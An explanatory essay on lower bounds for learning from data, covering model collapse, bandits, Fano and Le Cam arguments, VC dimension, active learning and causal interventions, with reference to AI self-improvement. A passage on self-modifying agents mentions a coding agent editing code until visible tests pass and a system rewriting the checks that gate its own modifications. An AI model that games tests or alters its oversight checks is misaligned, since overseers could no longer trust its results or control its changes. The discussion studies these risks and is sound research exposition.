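# Lower bounds on the data and interaction a learning system needs

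## What do these lower bounds say, and why ask about open interaction?

Learning theory is the branch of statistics and computer science that studies how much a system can learn from a given amount of data. An upper bound is a proof that a particular method reaches a certain accuracy with a certain amount of data. A lower bound is a proof that every learner needs at least a certain amount of data to reach that accuracy on some problem in a stated class. Foster and Rakhlin (2023) note in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* that an upper bound requires only one working algorithm, while a lower bound requires an argument that covers all algorithms.

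Lower bounds bear on the old question of whether artificial intelligence could improve itself without limit. The mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could design better machines, which would design better ones still. Each step requires evidence that the new design is better, and lower bounds give the minimum data or interaction needed to get that evidence. One family of arguments against unlimited self-improvement does not use lower bounds and instead assumes that the system receives no new data.

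### The closed-loop argument

The argument rests on a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Mutual information, written I(X;Y), measures how much knowledge of Y reduces uncertainty about X. Let X be some fact about the world, Y the data that a system holds about it, and Z anything that the system computes from Y without looking at X again. Then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

The output of processing cannot contain more information about the world than the original data did. For example, sharpening a blurred photograph cannot recover a number plate that the lens never resolved.

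Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, work out what happens when a language model trains on its own output. Such models usually train by log-loss: the penalty for each outcome is −log of the probability that the model gave it. Let Q be the present model's distribution over texts and R the distribution of a successor that learns from Q's samples. The successor's expected loss is

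H(Q) + KL(Q‖R).

The first term, the entropy of Q, does not depend on R. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how much evidence one observation gives, on average, for Q against R. It is never negative and is zero only when R equals Q, so the successor with the lowest loss is a copy of its parent. Suppose a model believes that a fair coin lands heads 70% of the time. Training on the model's own samples favours a successor that repeats this mistake, which has a loss of 0.88 bits per toss, over one with the correct belief of 50%, which has a loss of 1 bit.

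Small samples make matters worse. In a simple model where each generation copies the frequencies in N samples from the last, Zenil and colleagues show that diversity (the chance that two random draws differ) shrinks on average by a fraction 1/N per generation. With N = 100, about 37% of the diversity remains after 100 generations. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) gives an example in which the judge drifts. A model that graded outputs was trained repeatedly on its own earlier verdicts, and its acceptance rate fell round after round until it rejected nearly everything, although the outputs had not changed. The inequality implies only that the verdicts can gain no new information about quality, and a different judge might become more lenient instead.

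This rules out less than it first appears to, because Shannon's measure of information ignores how much computation a learner needs. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give the example of AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play without any human games. The rules of its games and its learning algorithm are both short to write down, so by Shannon's measure it learned almost nothing, which is plainly wrong. A learner with limited computing power can gain usable knowledge by working out consequences of what it already has. Zenil and colleagues accept this and illustrate it with a list of n boxes, one of which contains a prize, and a learner that has time to open only some of them. With 1,024 boxes, the full list determines the prize's position, which is 10 bits of information, but a learner that has opened half of them has gained 5.5 bits on average. More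 computation brings the learner closer to the 10-bit limit but doesn't raise it. They also treat self-play in chess or Go as open in the relevant sense, since the rules determine who won whatever the player believes.

The closed-loop argument is strongest for facts that the system's data do not settle, such as whether a drug works, how a material fails or what customers will do. It applies only while the system is cut off from those facts. A system can be autonomous without being cut off. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, use "closed loop" for a system that generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review, and such a system could still run a laboratory. For the data-processing inequality, a loop is closed only if its data and judgements all come from the system itself. Under open interaction, new outcomes keep arriving from outside,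 so the evidence grows and the inequality sets no fixed ceiling.

### How little outside data is enough?

A small amount can be enough, if it keeps coming. Zenil and colleagues model a system that mixes a share αₜ of outside data, with the true distribution P, into each round t of training:

Qₜ₊₁ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ.

Each round multiplies the distance between model and truth by 1 − αₜ, where αₜ is that round's share. After t rounds, the remaining fraction of the original distance is βₜ = (1 − α₀)(1 − α₁)…(1 − αₜ₋₁). If no share equals one, this product goes to zero exactly when the shares sum to infinity, which can happen even if the shares shrink towards zero.

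Even if the share of outside data, αₜ, shrinks to zero, it can still correct the model, depending on how fast it shrinks. If αₜ = 1/(t+2), outside data make up a half of the first round, a third of the second and a quarter of the third. The fraction of the original error left after t rounds is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … = 1/(t+1), which is 1% after 99 rounds. If αₜ = 1/(t+2)² instead, the shares are a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, and they add up to only about 0.64 over all time. The fraction of the error left is then (t+2)/(2(t+1)), which is 0.505 after 99 rounds and never falls below one half.

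That calculation assumes each distribution is known exactly. For the case of Nₜ samples per round, Zenil and colleagues add a second condition, that Nₜαₜ, the average number of outside samples in a round, must grow without limit. In their example, αₜ = 1/(t+2) and Nₜ = (t+2)². Over the first hundred rounds, about 5,150 of some 348,550 samples, or 1.5%, come from outside.

These results establish that convergence is possible, but not how accurate the model is after a given number of outside samples or whether another method would need fewer. *Model non-collapse* (Kanabar and Gastpar, 2025) studies this for a similar loop, in which real and synthetic samples arrive mixed and unlabelled and the learner keeps every batch. If the real share stays above some fixed level, the mixing increases the best achievable error by at most a constant factor. If the share falls toward zero, a batch of n samples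 with real share α generally counts for only about nα² real samples, although it contains nα of them. In one example with the same shape as the schedule above, batches grow as t² and real shares shrink as 1/t. The best achievable squared error then falls as 1/t, compared with 1/t² for a learner who knows which samples are real. By the nα² rule, the 5,150 outside samples in the schedule above would count for roughly 100, up to a constant factor.

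The remedy is simple, at least for a system that runs its own experiments, because it can record which results came from the world. The penalty for mixing then disappears, and the error depends on the number of real observations. Kanabar and Gastpar caution that their theorems do not transfer directly to practical systems. Even a learner with perfect records still needs enough real observations, and the classical lower bounds describe how many.

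### Two treatments

A doctor has two treatments for the same illness. Treatment A cures 50% of patients and treatment B cures 60%, but the doctor does not know this. The difference between the two rates is the gap, Δ = 0.1.

This is a bandit problem, in which a learner chooses repeatedly among options (arms) whose average rewards are unknown. The name comes from slot machines. In the basic version, described in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), the learner picks one of k arms in each of T rounds and sees a reward for that arm only. The doctor never finds out what the other treatment would have done for the same patient, so if she always prescribes A, she learns nothing about B.

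There are two ways to measure how difficult her learning problem is. One is sample complexity, the number of observations needed to reach accuracy ε with error probability at most δ. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, she must name a treatment whose cure rate is within five percentage points of the best, with at most a 1% chance of error. Here, she must name B. If the cure rates were 50% and 53%, either treatment would be acceptable. For cure rates near one half, the number of patients needed to tell two treatments apart grows as 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between their cure rates, so halving the gap quadruples the number of patients. Finding the single best treatment, or "arm", with a stated confidence and as few trials as possible is called best-arm identification.

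Regret is the reward lost while learning, compared with acting optimally from the start. If μ* is the best average reward and μ(aₜ) the average reward of the arm picked in round t, then

R(T) = μ*T − [μ(a₁) + … + μ(a_T)].

Suppose the doctor has 1,000 patients. If she alternates treatments, 500 patients get the worse one and she loses 50 expected cures. If she gives each treatment to 100 patients and then gives the other 800 whichever looks better, she loses 10 expected cures if that is B and 90 if it is A. A looks better in about 8% of trials of that size, so the expected loss is about 16 cures. A third quantity, simple regret, measures only how far the option finally chosen falls short of the best one. It is zero if she ends with B and 0.1 if she ends with A.

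The appropriate measure depends on where the testing happens. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that low regret does not guarantee a useful solution at the end, since the learner's policy may change at every step. For an AI system that tests a new version offline before replacing the current one, sample complexity is the natural measure. If every trial happens on real users, regret also matters.

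Many tasks do not fit the bandit model because each choice changes the situation the learner faces next. For example, a patient's condition each week depends partly on last week's dose. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes such a task with S states, A actions, random transitions between states, and rewards. Learning often proceeds in K episodes of H steps each, such as K patients with H weekly visits. *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats a bandit as an MDP with a single state. Learning gets harder with more states. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists three difficulties that ordinary supervised learning does not have: the learner's actions influence the data it sees, credit for a good result has to be divided among many decisions, and the mix of states shifts whenever the policy changes.

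### Hardest case, particular case, average case

A lower bound on regret also depends on which problems it covers. A minimax bound applies to the hardest problem in a class. *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* reproduces a standard minimax bound for bandits, which says that for any algorithm, some set of arms gives an expected regret of at least (1/24)√(kT). With two treatments and 1,000 patients, that is 1.9 lost cures. The hard cases have a gap of about √(k/T) between arms, here 4.5 percentage points. The doctor would soon notice a much larger gap, and would lose few cures by never finding a much smaller one.

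An instance-dependent bound is a bound for one particular problem, such as 50% against 60%. The classic result, from Lai and Robbins in 1985, is that regret must grow at least in proportion to log T, at a rate that depends on the arms. It applies only to algorithms that are "uniformly good", which *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) defines as having regret that grows more slowly than any positive power of T on every problem. Without that condition the theorem would be false, because a doctor who always prescribes B has no regret when B is better. The minimax bound grows with √T, which increases about 32-fold between 1,000 and 1,000,000 patients, while log T only doubles. *Mathematics of statistical sequential decision-making* (2024) notes that a policy can be optimal by one of these standards and perform poorly by the other.

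Bayesian regret is regret averaged over a prior distribution on possible worlds. Suppose earlier research gives the doctor 95% confidence that B is better by ten points, and leaves a 5% chance that it is worse by ten. If she prescribes B to all 1,000 patients without any trial, her expected loss is 0.05 × 0.1 × 1,000, or 5 cures. The loss is small because she already has most of the information that the experiment would have given her. Slivkins explains that if every algorithm has high regret on average over some set of problems, then each algorithm has high regret on at least one of them. A Bayesian lower bound therefore implies a minimax one, but a minimax bound does not imply a Bayesian one for a given prior, because that prior may assign the hardest problem almost no weight.

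### What a lower bound does not say

*Bayesian Exploration* (2016) explains that a lower bound on regret means a given family of problems is hard for any algorithm, though a learner may still do well on many members of the family. The choice of family, which Foster and Rakhlin describe as the learner's prior knowledge about its environment, matters a great deal. With no assumptions, a learner needs a number of examples that grows with the number of possible inputs. If it can narrow the candidates to a finite set F of prediction rules, its excess error is at most of order √(log|F|/T) after T examples, however many inputs there are. Squaring the number of candidate rules only doubles the data required for the same guarantee. A system that knows more about its problem faces a smaller family, and the bound for the larger family may no longer apply to it.

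A lower bound is a number of observations, not a length of time. A thousand patients provide the same number of observations whether fifty hospitals treat them in one month or one clinic treats them over ten years. A faster computer does not reduce the number required, though it may produce the observations sooner when the experiment is itself a computation. How fast a self-improving system could gather its data is a separate and disputed question.

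Finally, the bound may be far below what present methods use. The minimax theorem guarantees a loss of at least 1.9 cures in the doctor's thousand patients, while her trial followed by a commitment lost about 16. Such a gap can come from a weak proof, a wasteful method, or both, and only a better proof or a better method can show which. For minimax questions, Foster and Rakhlin regard the theory as essentially complete when each round involves a single decision, but still in development when decisions unfold over many steps. A system that needs enormous amounts of data today might need far less with a different algorithm, and a lower bound far below current use doesn't rule that out.

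## How can one prove that no learner could do with less data?

A lower bound covers every possible learner, so its proof must depend on the data and not on how any particular learner works. The simplest such proof, Le Cam's two-point method, uses two possible worlds that require different answers but produce nearly the same data. A learner that sees only the data must act nearly the same way in both worlds, so it will often be wrong in at least one.

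### A coin in two worlds

Suppose a coin lands heads either 50% or 52% of the time. A learner has to find out which, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case (δ = 0.05).

Each toss provides a little evidence, usually measured as the logarithm of the outcome's probability in one world divided by its probability in the other. A head adds log(0.52/0.50), or 0.039, in favour of 52%, and a tail subtracts log(0.50/0.48), or 0.041. If the coin lands heads 52% of the time, the average gain per toss is 0.0008, which is the KL divergence between the two worlds. A single toss moves the total up or down by about fifty times that amount, so the learner needs many tosses before the trend outweighs the random variation.

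Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, list a relation that limits accuracy based on this divergence. Over n independent tosses the total divergence is n × 0.0008, and the probability of any given answer can differ between the two worlds by at most the square root of half that total. After 100 tosses the difference is at most 20 percentage points, so no learner can bring both error rates below 40%. For example, a learner that answers "52%" with probability 0.6 when this is correct must also give that answer with probability at least 0.4 when it is wrong.

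A sharper calculation gives the number of tosses for δ = 0.05. The learner must answer "52%" at least 95% of the time in one world and at most 5% of the time in the other. The KL divergence between answers with those two probabilities is

d(0.95, 0.05) = 0.95 log(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.95) = 2.65.

The learner computes its answer from the tosses, so by the data-processing inequality its answers cannot differ more between the worlds than the tosses do. Therefore n × 0.0008 must be at least 2.65, which means the learner needs at least about 3,310 tosses.

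A known method nearly matches this bound. Abraham Wald's sequential test adds up the evidence after every toss and stops when the total reaches 2.94 in either direction, which corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. It uses about 3,310 tosses on average. A test that fixes the number of tosses in advance needs about 6,800, because it cannot stop early when the result is clear. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014) report in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* that, for normally distributed outcomes, the ratio between the two sample sizes approaches four as δ shrinks.

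The same bound applies to estimation. A learner that could estimate the coin's rate to within less than one percentage point could identify the coin by picking the nearer of the two rates, so it needs at least as many tosses. The hard part of such a proof is usually choosing the worlds, which Scarlett and Cevher describe as something of an art. The worlds must differ enough that no answer is acceptable in two of them, but worlds that differ too much are easy to tell apart and give a weak bound.

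For rates near one half, the divergence is about 2Δ², so the number of trials grows as 1/Δ². Telling 50% from 51% takes about 13,250 coin tosses. A gap of a given size is easier to detect when events are rare. If a machine fails 1% of the time, ruling out a failure rate of 3% takes about 290 trials.

### Learners that choose what to observe

The learner with the coin could only decide when to stop. A doctor also decides which treatment each patient gets, and might hope to learn faster by choosing well. Kaufmann and colleagues prove an inequality that covers every such strategy. Let E[Nₐ] be the expected number of times the learner tries option a in the true world, and let KLₐ be the divergence between the outcomes of that option in the true world and in some other world. If the two worlds call for different answers, and the learner errs with probability at most δ in each, then

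E[N₁]·KL₁ + E[N₂]·KL₂ + … + E[N_k]·KL_k ≥ d(1 − δ, δ).

The right-hand side is 2.65 for δ = 0.05 and 6.89 for δ = 0.001, so cutting the chance of error by a factor of 50 takes only 2.6 times as much evidence.

Suppose the learner can toss any of three coins to find out which of two worlds it is in. The first coin lands heads 50% of the time in one world and 52% in the other, the second 50% and 60%, and the third 50% in both. Each toss of the first coin adds 0.0008 to the sum, each toss of the second adds about 0.0204, and each toss of the third adds nothing. A learner that divides its tosses equally among the coins needs at least 375 tosses on average, while one that uses only the second coin needs at least 130. No strategy can need fewer than 130 on average, because no toss adds more than 0.0204.

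Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, give a short proof that the inequality still holds when the learner uses earlier outcomes to choose its next coin. They split the divergence between the two possible records of the whole experiment into one contribution per round. The learner's choice of coin contributes nothing, because it follows from the earlier outcomes by the same rule in both worlds. Only the new outcome contributes, and its average contribution is the KL divergence of the chosen coin, so even a learner that always picks the most informative coin cannot average more than that coin's divergence per round. The data-processing inequality then applies to the final answer as before.

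The learner doesn't know which other world it has to rule out, and the inequality must hold for all of them. In one such world, the doctor's treatment A cures slightly more than 60% of patients instead of 50%, while B still cures 60%. Only patients who receive A provide evidence against this world. Bounds for best-arm identification come from applying the inequality to each of these worlds.

The inequality also gives bounds on regret, because it holds for any quantity between 0 and 1 calculated from the learner's record. Garivier and colleagues apply it to the share of rounds that the learner spends on each option, and recover Lai and Robbins's logarithmic bound in a few lines. They also prove that regret grows almost in proportion to the number of rounds at first, while the learner has too little evidence to favour any option. Logarithmic growth starts later, and in many applications the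 learner may never run long enough to reach it.

### Many possible worlds

Often a learner has to single out one possibility among a great many, and comparing them two at a time gives too low a bound. Suppose the true world is one of M equally likely ones, so that identifying it exactly takes log₂ M bits. Fano's inequality implies that a learner with error probability at most δ must have gained at least

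(1 − δ) log₂ M − 1

bits of information about which world is true. The number of observations must be at least this figure divided by the most bits that a single observation can provide. For two worlds the formula gives a negative number, so that case needs the separate argument above.

Scarlett and Cevher apply the inequality to group testing. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 blood samples, ten of them infected, and can mix samples so that a single test shows whether any sample in the mixture is infected. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of ten, so identifying the right one takes 77.8 bits. With δ = 0.05, the laboratory needs at least 72.9 bits. A perfect test provides at most one bit, so the laboratory needs at least 73 tests. If each test is wrong 10% of the time, it provides at most 0.53 bits, and the minimum rises to 138 tests. If each test is wrong 40% of the time, the minimum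 is about 2,500.

These figures still hold if the laboratory chooses each mixture after seeing all the earlier results. For large collections of samples, requiring the laboratory to find just 90% of the infected ones lowers the bound by only about a tenth.

Fano's method needs some adjustment for learners that choose their own data, because the information they gain depends on their choices. Chen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction*, use linear bandits to illustrate the difficulty. In these problems, the average reward of an option is a weighted sum of its features, and the number of trials required grows with the square of the number of features. An earlier general method for interactive learners, which extends the two-world argument, gives a bound that grows only in proportion to the number of features. With 100 features, that bound is too low by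 a factor of about 100, because it accounts for the difficulty of exploring but not of estimating many weights at once.

Their own method handles both. It measures how often a learner would reach a good decision by luck if its data came from a reference world instead of the true one, then bounds how much more often it could succeed with the true data. The resulting theory determines which bandit problems a learner can solve in a finite number of rounds, but its upper and lower bounds on that number can still differ exponentially.

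### Classes of prediction rules

Many learners have to find a good prediction rule in an infinite class, so counting the rules doesn't help. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension instead measures the size of a class by the largest number of inputs that its rules can label "yes" or "no" in every possible combination. For example, rules that answer "yes" to every number above some threshold have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single number either label but can't label the smaller of two numbers "yes" and the larger "no". Rules that answer "yes" wherever a polynomial of degree k is positive have VC dimension k + 1.

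If some rule in the class labels every input correctly, a learner needs on the order of d/ε examples to reach an error rate of ε, where d is the VC dimension of the class. If the labels are noisy, or no rule in the class is perfect, it needs on the order of d/ε² examples to get within ε of the best rule's error rate. Both bounds also include a term that grows with log(1/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure.

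The noise-free bound comes from rare inputs. Polynomial rules of degree 100 have d = 101, so they can label some set of 101 inputs in every possible way. Suppose one of these inputs makes up 98% of all examples, the other 100 share the remaining 2% equally, and coin flips decide the labels. The learner must have an average error rate of at most 0.5%. On average it will mislabel half of the inputs it has not seen, so it must see at least 50 of the 100 rare ones. Only one example in 50 is rare, so it needs at least 2,500 examples. Doubling d or halving ε roughly doubles this number.

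With noisy labels, each input is like a separate coin. Suppose all 101 inputs are equally common, and each is labeled "yes" either 49% or 51% of the time. The best rule picks the likelier label for every input, and each wrong pick lowers accuracy on that input by two percentage points. To come within 0.5 points of the best rule, the learner must pick correctly for at least three-quarters of the inputs. By the two-world argument, this takes about 690 examples per input, or 69,000 in total. If ε is half as large, the two rates in the corresponding hard case are half as far apart, and the learner needs four times as many examples.

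In learning theory, the no-free-lunch theorem concerns a learner that assumes nothing about the correct rule. Suppose there are 2m equally common inputs, each with one of two labels, and the learner sees m labelled examples. At least half of the inputs remain unseen. If every labelling is equally likely, the learner mislabels half of those on average, for an expected error rate of at least 25%. This holds for every m, so if the class of possible rules has infinite VC dimension, no number of examples is enough for all problems. Choosing which m inputs to look at doesn't help, since the other labels are still random.

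The theorem therefore rules out a universal learner, one that succeeds on every problem from a fixed amount of data. Some learners can still do better than others in the actual world, where labels are seldom assigned at random. In practice, a learner must favour some rules over others before it sees the data. A system that can rewrite itself may change which rules it considers and so lose the restriction that made learning possible.

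### Learners that modify themselves

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study this possibility in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. One of their examples is a coding agent that edits a program until the visible tests pass. They ask when a learner that revises itself on limited evidence remains distribution-free learnable, meaning that for any ε and δ some fixed number of examples is enough whatever the distribution of the data. They prove that learnability survives if and only if the family of all prediction rules the system could reach by modifying itself has finite VC dimension.

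A self-modifying system may be unable to learn from any amount of data, even if every version of it is simple. A system that holds a single fixed rule at any moment has a VC dimension of zero at that moment, but if its modifications could lead it to any rule, the combined family of rules it could reach has infinite VC dimension. The proof applies the classical VC bounds to this combined family. The usual number of examples is enough if the family's dimension is finite, but no number is enough if it is infinite.

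Their polynomial example shows how a system's VC dimension could become unbounded. The learner starts with polynomial rules of low degree and may raise the degree by one whenever that improves its score on the data at hand. Each increase expands the set of rules it can express. It may also switch to a different training method, which changes only how it searches those rules. With 20 distinct inputs, some polynomial of degree 19 fits any set of labels perfectly, including random ones, so a score that rewards fit can favour a higher degree even when there is nothing to learn. If the system caps the degree at 20, the VC dimension never exceeds 21, but without a cap it may have no limit.

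It is less certain that real systems would keep adding capacity like this. A learner scored only on fit gains nothing from a higher degree once it fits its 20 points perfectly, though more noisy data could start the growth again. To prove that capacity grows without end, Wang and colleagues assume that the system's score includes a bonus for capacity itself. They also acknowledge that large neural networks often learn far better than worst-case bounds suggest. Losing the guarantee for every distribution need not hurt a system's performance on the distribution it faces. A learner that raises its degree slowly as data accumulate can converge on the best polynomial rule, but nobody can state in advance a number of examples that will be enough for every distribution.

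Wang and colleagues propose a "Two-Gate" rule to preserve the guarantee. The system accepts a modification only if the new version passes two checks:

- Its error on a separate validation set is lower than the old version's by at least 2ε_V + τ. Here ε_V is the largest likely measurement error for any rule in the permitted family, and τ is a safety margin.
- All the rules it can express belong to a family chosen before anyone looked at the validation data, with VC dimension at most K.

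Each of the two measured error rates may be off by up to ε_V, so a measured improvement of 2ε_V + τ implies a true improvement of at least τ. This also limits the number of modifications. If the error rate starts at 30%, the best rule in the family has 10%, and τ is one percentage point, the system can accept at most 20 modifications.

The first check can require a lot of data. The measurement error ε_V is of order √((K + log(1/δ))/n), where n is the number of validation examples. If K = 21, δ = 0.05 and the unspecified constant factor is 1, then with 10,000 examples the measured error must fall by 9.8 percentage points plus τ. Reducing that requirement to one point plus τ takes nearly a million examples. The rule also fails if the system can rewrite the checks. Wang and colleagues say the checks need protection, such as outside enforcement, but do not claim to have solved the problem of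 how to secure that protection itself.

All of these guarantees assume that the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. A system that gathers its own data could easily violate this assumption. Suppose its 10,000 validation examples come from 100 long conversations, and the examples within each conversation are nearly identical. The data then amount to roughly 100 independent examples, and ε_V rises from about 5 percentage points to about 49, which makes the check useless. The system's own actions may also shift the distribution, for instance if customers ask different questions once a new version starts answering them. Wang and colleagues accept that adaptive or changing data would need different proofs, but expect a limit on the combined family to remain useful.

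Lower bounds depend on this assumption in different ways. The inequality of Kaufmann and colleagues holds even when the learner bases every choice on all its earlier results, and requires only that each option keep the same distribution of outcomes. The noise-free VC bound, however, assumes that examples arrive at random. In the example with 100 rare inputs, a learner that could request labels would need about 50 requests instead of 2,500 examples. In the noisy example, where every input is equally common, requesting labels would not lower the minimum of 69,000.

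## How much does it help to choose one's own experiments?

In active learning, a learner sees unlabelled inputs and chooses which ones to have labelled, while in passive learning it receives labelled examples drawn at random. Theorists usually count only the labels, because they assume that inputs are easy to get and that each label requires an experiment. Active learning needs exponentially fewer labels than passive learning on some problems and almost as many on others.

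### The best case

Suppose a component survives every temperature below some threshold and fails at every temperature above it. An engineer wants a rule that correctly predicts whether the component will fail at 99.9% of the temperatures it is used at (ε = 0.001). If she tests at random temperatures, she needs on the order of 1/ε, or 1,000, tests, because only results close to the threshold help locate it, and few random tests land there.

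If she can choose which temperatures to test, she sorts 1,000 temperatures from actual use and tests the middle one. If the component survives, the threshold lies in the upper half of the list, and otherwise in the lower half. Each test halves the remaining range, so ten tests are enough to locate the threshold. No strategy can guarantee this with nine, since nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 512 positions. For an error rate of one in a million, she needs about 20 chosen tests or on the order of a million random ones.

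### When each answer rules out little

*Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) shows that a small change to the problem can eliminate this saving. Suppose the inputs lie on a circle, and each rule uses a straight line to divide them, labeling inputs "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. Some lines cut off only a short arc containing a fraction ε of the inputs. With ε = 0.001, a thousand such arcs fit around the circle without overlapping. If the true rule labels one of these arcs "no" and everything else "yes", each "yes" the learner receives excludes only one arc. The learner must query about 500 arcs to have an even chance of finding the right one, so the number of labels still grows as 1/ε.

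Other lines are much easier to learn. If the true line cuts off 10% of the circle, the learner can query random points until it has seen both answers, which takes about ten labels. It can then find each end of the arc by binary search, using about 30 labels in total.

To measure the difference, Dasgupta considers all pairs of rules that fit the labels so far but disagree on more than ε of the inputs. A good query eliminates a large fraction of these pairs whatever the answer. If the best available query eliminates only a fraction ρ of them, the learner needs at least about 1/ρ labels for some rules. Roughly d/ρ labels are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension. For the temperature threshold, ρ is one half, and for the short arcs it is about ε.

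Better queries may exist outside the inputs the learner has been given. A line that clips the small circle divides a much larger circle around it into nearly equal halves. A learner that can query points on the larger circle soon finds a point with each label, and can then locate the line by binary search. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, compare learners that can invent inputs with learners that must pick from a given pool. For lines in the plane, inventing inputs reduces the number of labels needed from order 1/ε to order log(1/ε).

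Inventing inputs does not help with every class of rules. If a machine fails only within a narrow band of speeds, tests at other speeds give no sign of where the band lies. Theorists know exactly which classes allow an exponential saving when the learner has a fixed pool and labels are noise-free, but Wang and Dughmi have only a conjecture for learners that can invent inputs.

Even slight noise can make invented inputs useless. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) studies linear rules in many dimensions, with inputs that follow a normal distribution. Without noise, a learner can quickly find examples of the rarer label by querying points extremely far from the centre. An exponentially small amount of noise can make the answers at all those points worthless. The learner then has to search for the rarer label among ordinary inputs. If a fraction p of those inputs have that label,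 and p is at least ε, the search takes on the order of 1/p queries.

### When the answers are noisy

An exponential saving can survive random errors. Suppose each temperature test gives the wrong result 10% of the time. The engineer can run each of her ten tests seven times and take the majority result. This requires 70 runs and leaves less than a 3% chance that any of the ten majority results is wrong. *Robust Interactive Learning* (2011) notes that such noise, if the error rate is safely below one half, changes the number of queries only by constant and logarithmic factors.

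The saving shrinks when some labels are close to coin flips. Let the noise rate ν be the error rate of the best rule in the class. Kääriäinen (2006), in *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case*, proved that for any class, even thresholds, and any ν greater than ε, there is a distribution of data on which every active learner must request on the order of ν²/ε² labels. With ν = 10% and ε = 0.1%, the formula gives 10,000 labels, up to a constant factor, whereas ten were enough without noise. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) uses a related argument about coin tosses to derive a similar 1/ε² bound for rules with a single split.

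In *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008) raise the bound to order dν²/ε². Their hard case combines one common, easy input with d − 1 rarer ones whose labels are nearly random. With d = 101 and ν and ε as before, the common input makes up about 80% of examples and always has the label "yes". The other 100 are like the noisy inputs in the earlier VC example, and again need about 700 labels each.

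An active learner never queries the common input, so it needs about 70,000 labels. A passive learner needs about 350,000, because four in five of its examples are the common input. Choosing which inputs to label therefore reduces the number of labels by a factor of five here, and would reduce it by a factor of about fifty if ν were 1%, but in both cases the number grows as 1/ε².

The passive bound for this example is of order dν/ε², so choosing experiments saves a factor proportional to ν. Hanneke (2025) proves in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that, for every class of rules, some active learner achieves such a saving, at least in the term that dominates as ε shrinks. Earlier general methods had an extra factor in that term, which could cancel the saving.

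Experiments on real data have also found modest reductions in the number of labels needed. Beygelzimer and colleagues trained a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 5s, and it used less than a third of the labels to perform about as well as a passive learner. On five other datasets, another version of their method requested between 40% and 82% of the labels, and its error rates were never more than one percentage point above passive learning's.

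A class may also lack a perfect rule because the true pattern is too complicated for it, even though every input has a fixed label. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) finds that active learning may save many more labels in this case. It gives an argument for classes of two rules and leaves the general question open.

### When each measurement covers many possibilities

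Some experiments return a number instead of a label. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 samples, ten of which contain a contaminant. Each measurement gives a weighted sum of the concentrations plus random noise, and the squares of the weights may add up to at most 1. Fixing the weights in advance seems wasteful, because nearly all the effort goes to clean samples. A laboratory that adjusts the weights as results come in could use half its measurements to find the ten contaminated samples and the rest to measure only those. If the search succeeded, the mean squared error could be hundreds of times smaller than with fixed weights.

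Arias-Castro, Candès and Davenport (2011) prove in *On the Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Sensing* that no strategy can achieve this in general. Let n be the number of samples, k the number contaminated, m the number of measurements and σ² the noise variance. In the worst case, every adaptive strategy has a mean squared error of at least a constant times kσ²/m. Random weights fixed in advance already achieve an error within a logarithmic factor of this bound. Adaptation can therefore reduce the worst-case error by at most a factor of order log(n/k), which is about 7 here, rather than n/k, which is 1,000.

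The worst case is a contaminant slightly too weak to locate. Each measurement has one unit of squared weight to divide among the n samples, so after m measurements a sample has received m/n units on average. If the contaminant's concentration is μ times the standard deviation of the noise, the average evidence about whether a given sample contains it is at most about μ²m/2n. With 2,500 measurements and μ = 2, this bound is 0.5, far below the 2.65 that a 5% error rate requires. The laboratory uses up its measurements before it knows where to concentrate them, so any strategy makes at least five mistakes on average in listing the ten contaminated samples.

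Choosing measurements adaptively helps much more when the signal is strong. Arias-Castro and colleagues simulated a search for one nonzero value among 512 positions, using 128 measurements. Adaptive and fixed methods had similar worst-case errors, but once the signal passed a critical strength, the adaptive methods' error fell rapidly towards the level achievable when the position is known from the start.

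### When only an intervention can settle the question

In the problems so far, a passive learner could reach the same answer with enough data, but for questions about cause and effect, even unlimited passive data may not be enough.

Suppose a machine is hot half the time, and it vibrates 90% of the time when hot and 10% of the time when cool. Heat might cause the vibration, or vibration might cause the heat. If vibration causes the heat, the machine vibrates half the time, and it is hot 90% of the time when it vibrates and 10% of the time when it doesn't. Both causal models give the same frequencies: hot and vibrating 45% of the time, cool and still 45%, and each of the other two combinations 5%. Models that predict the same passive data are observationally equivalent. The KL divergence between their predicted distributions is zero, so even a million passive records provide no evidence for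 one over the other.

An engineer can test whether heat causes vibration or vibration causes heat by tossing a coin to decide whether to heat or cool the machine. If heat is the cause, the machine still vibrates 90% of the time when hot and 10% when cool. If vibration is the cause, changing the temperature doesn't affect vibration, so the machine vibrates half the time either way. When heat is the cause, each trial adds 0.37 to the evidence on average, so the engineer needs at least about seven trials to reduce the chance of error to 5%.

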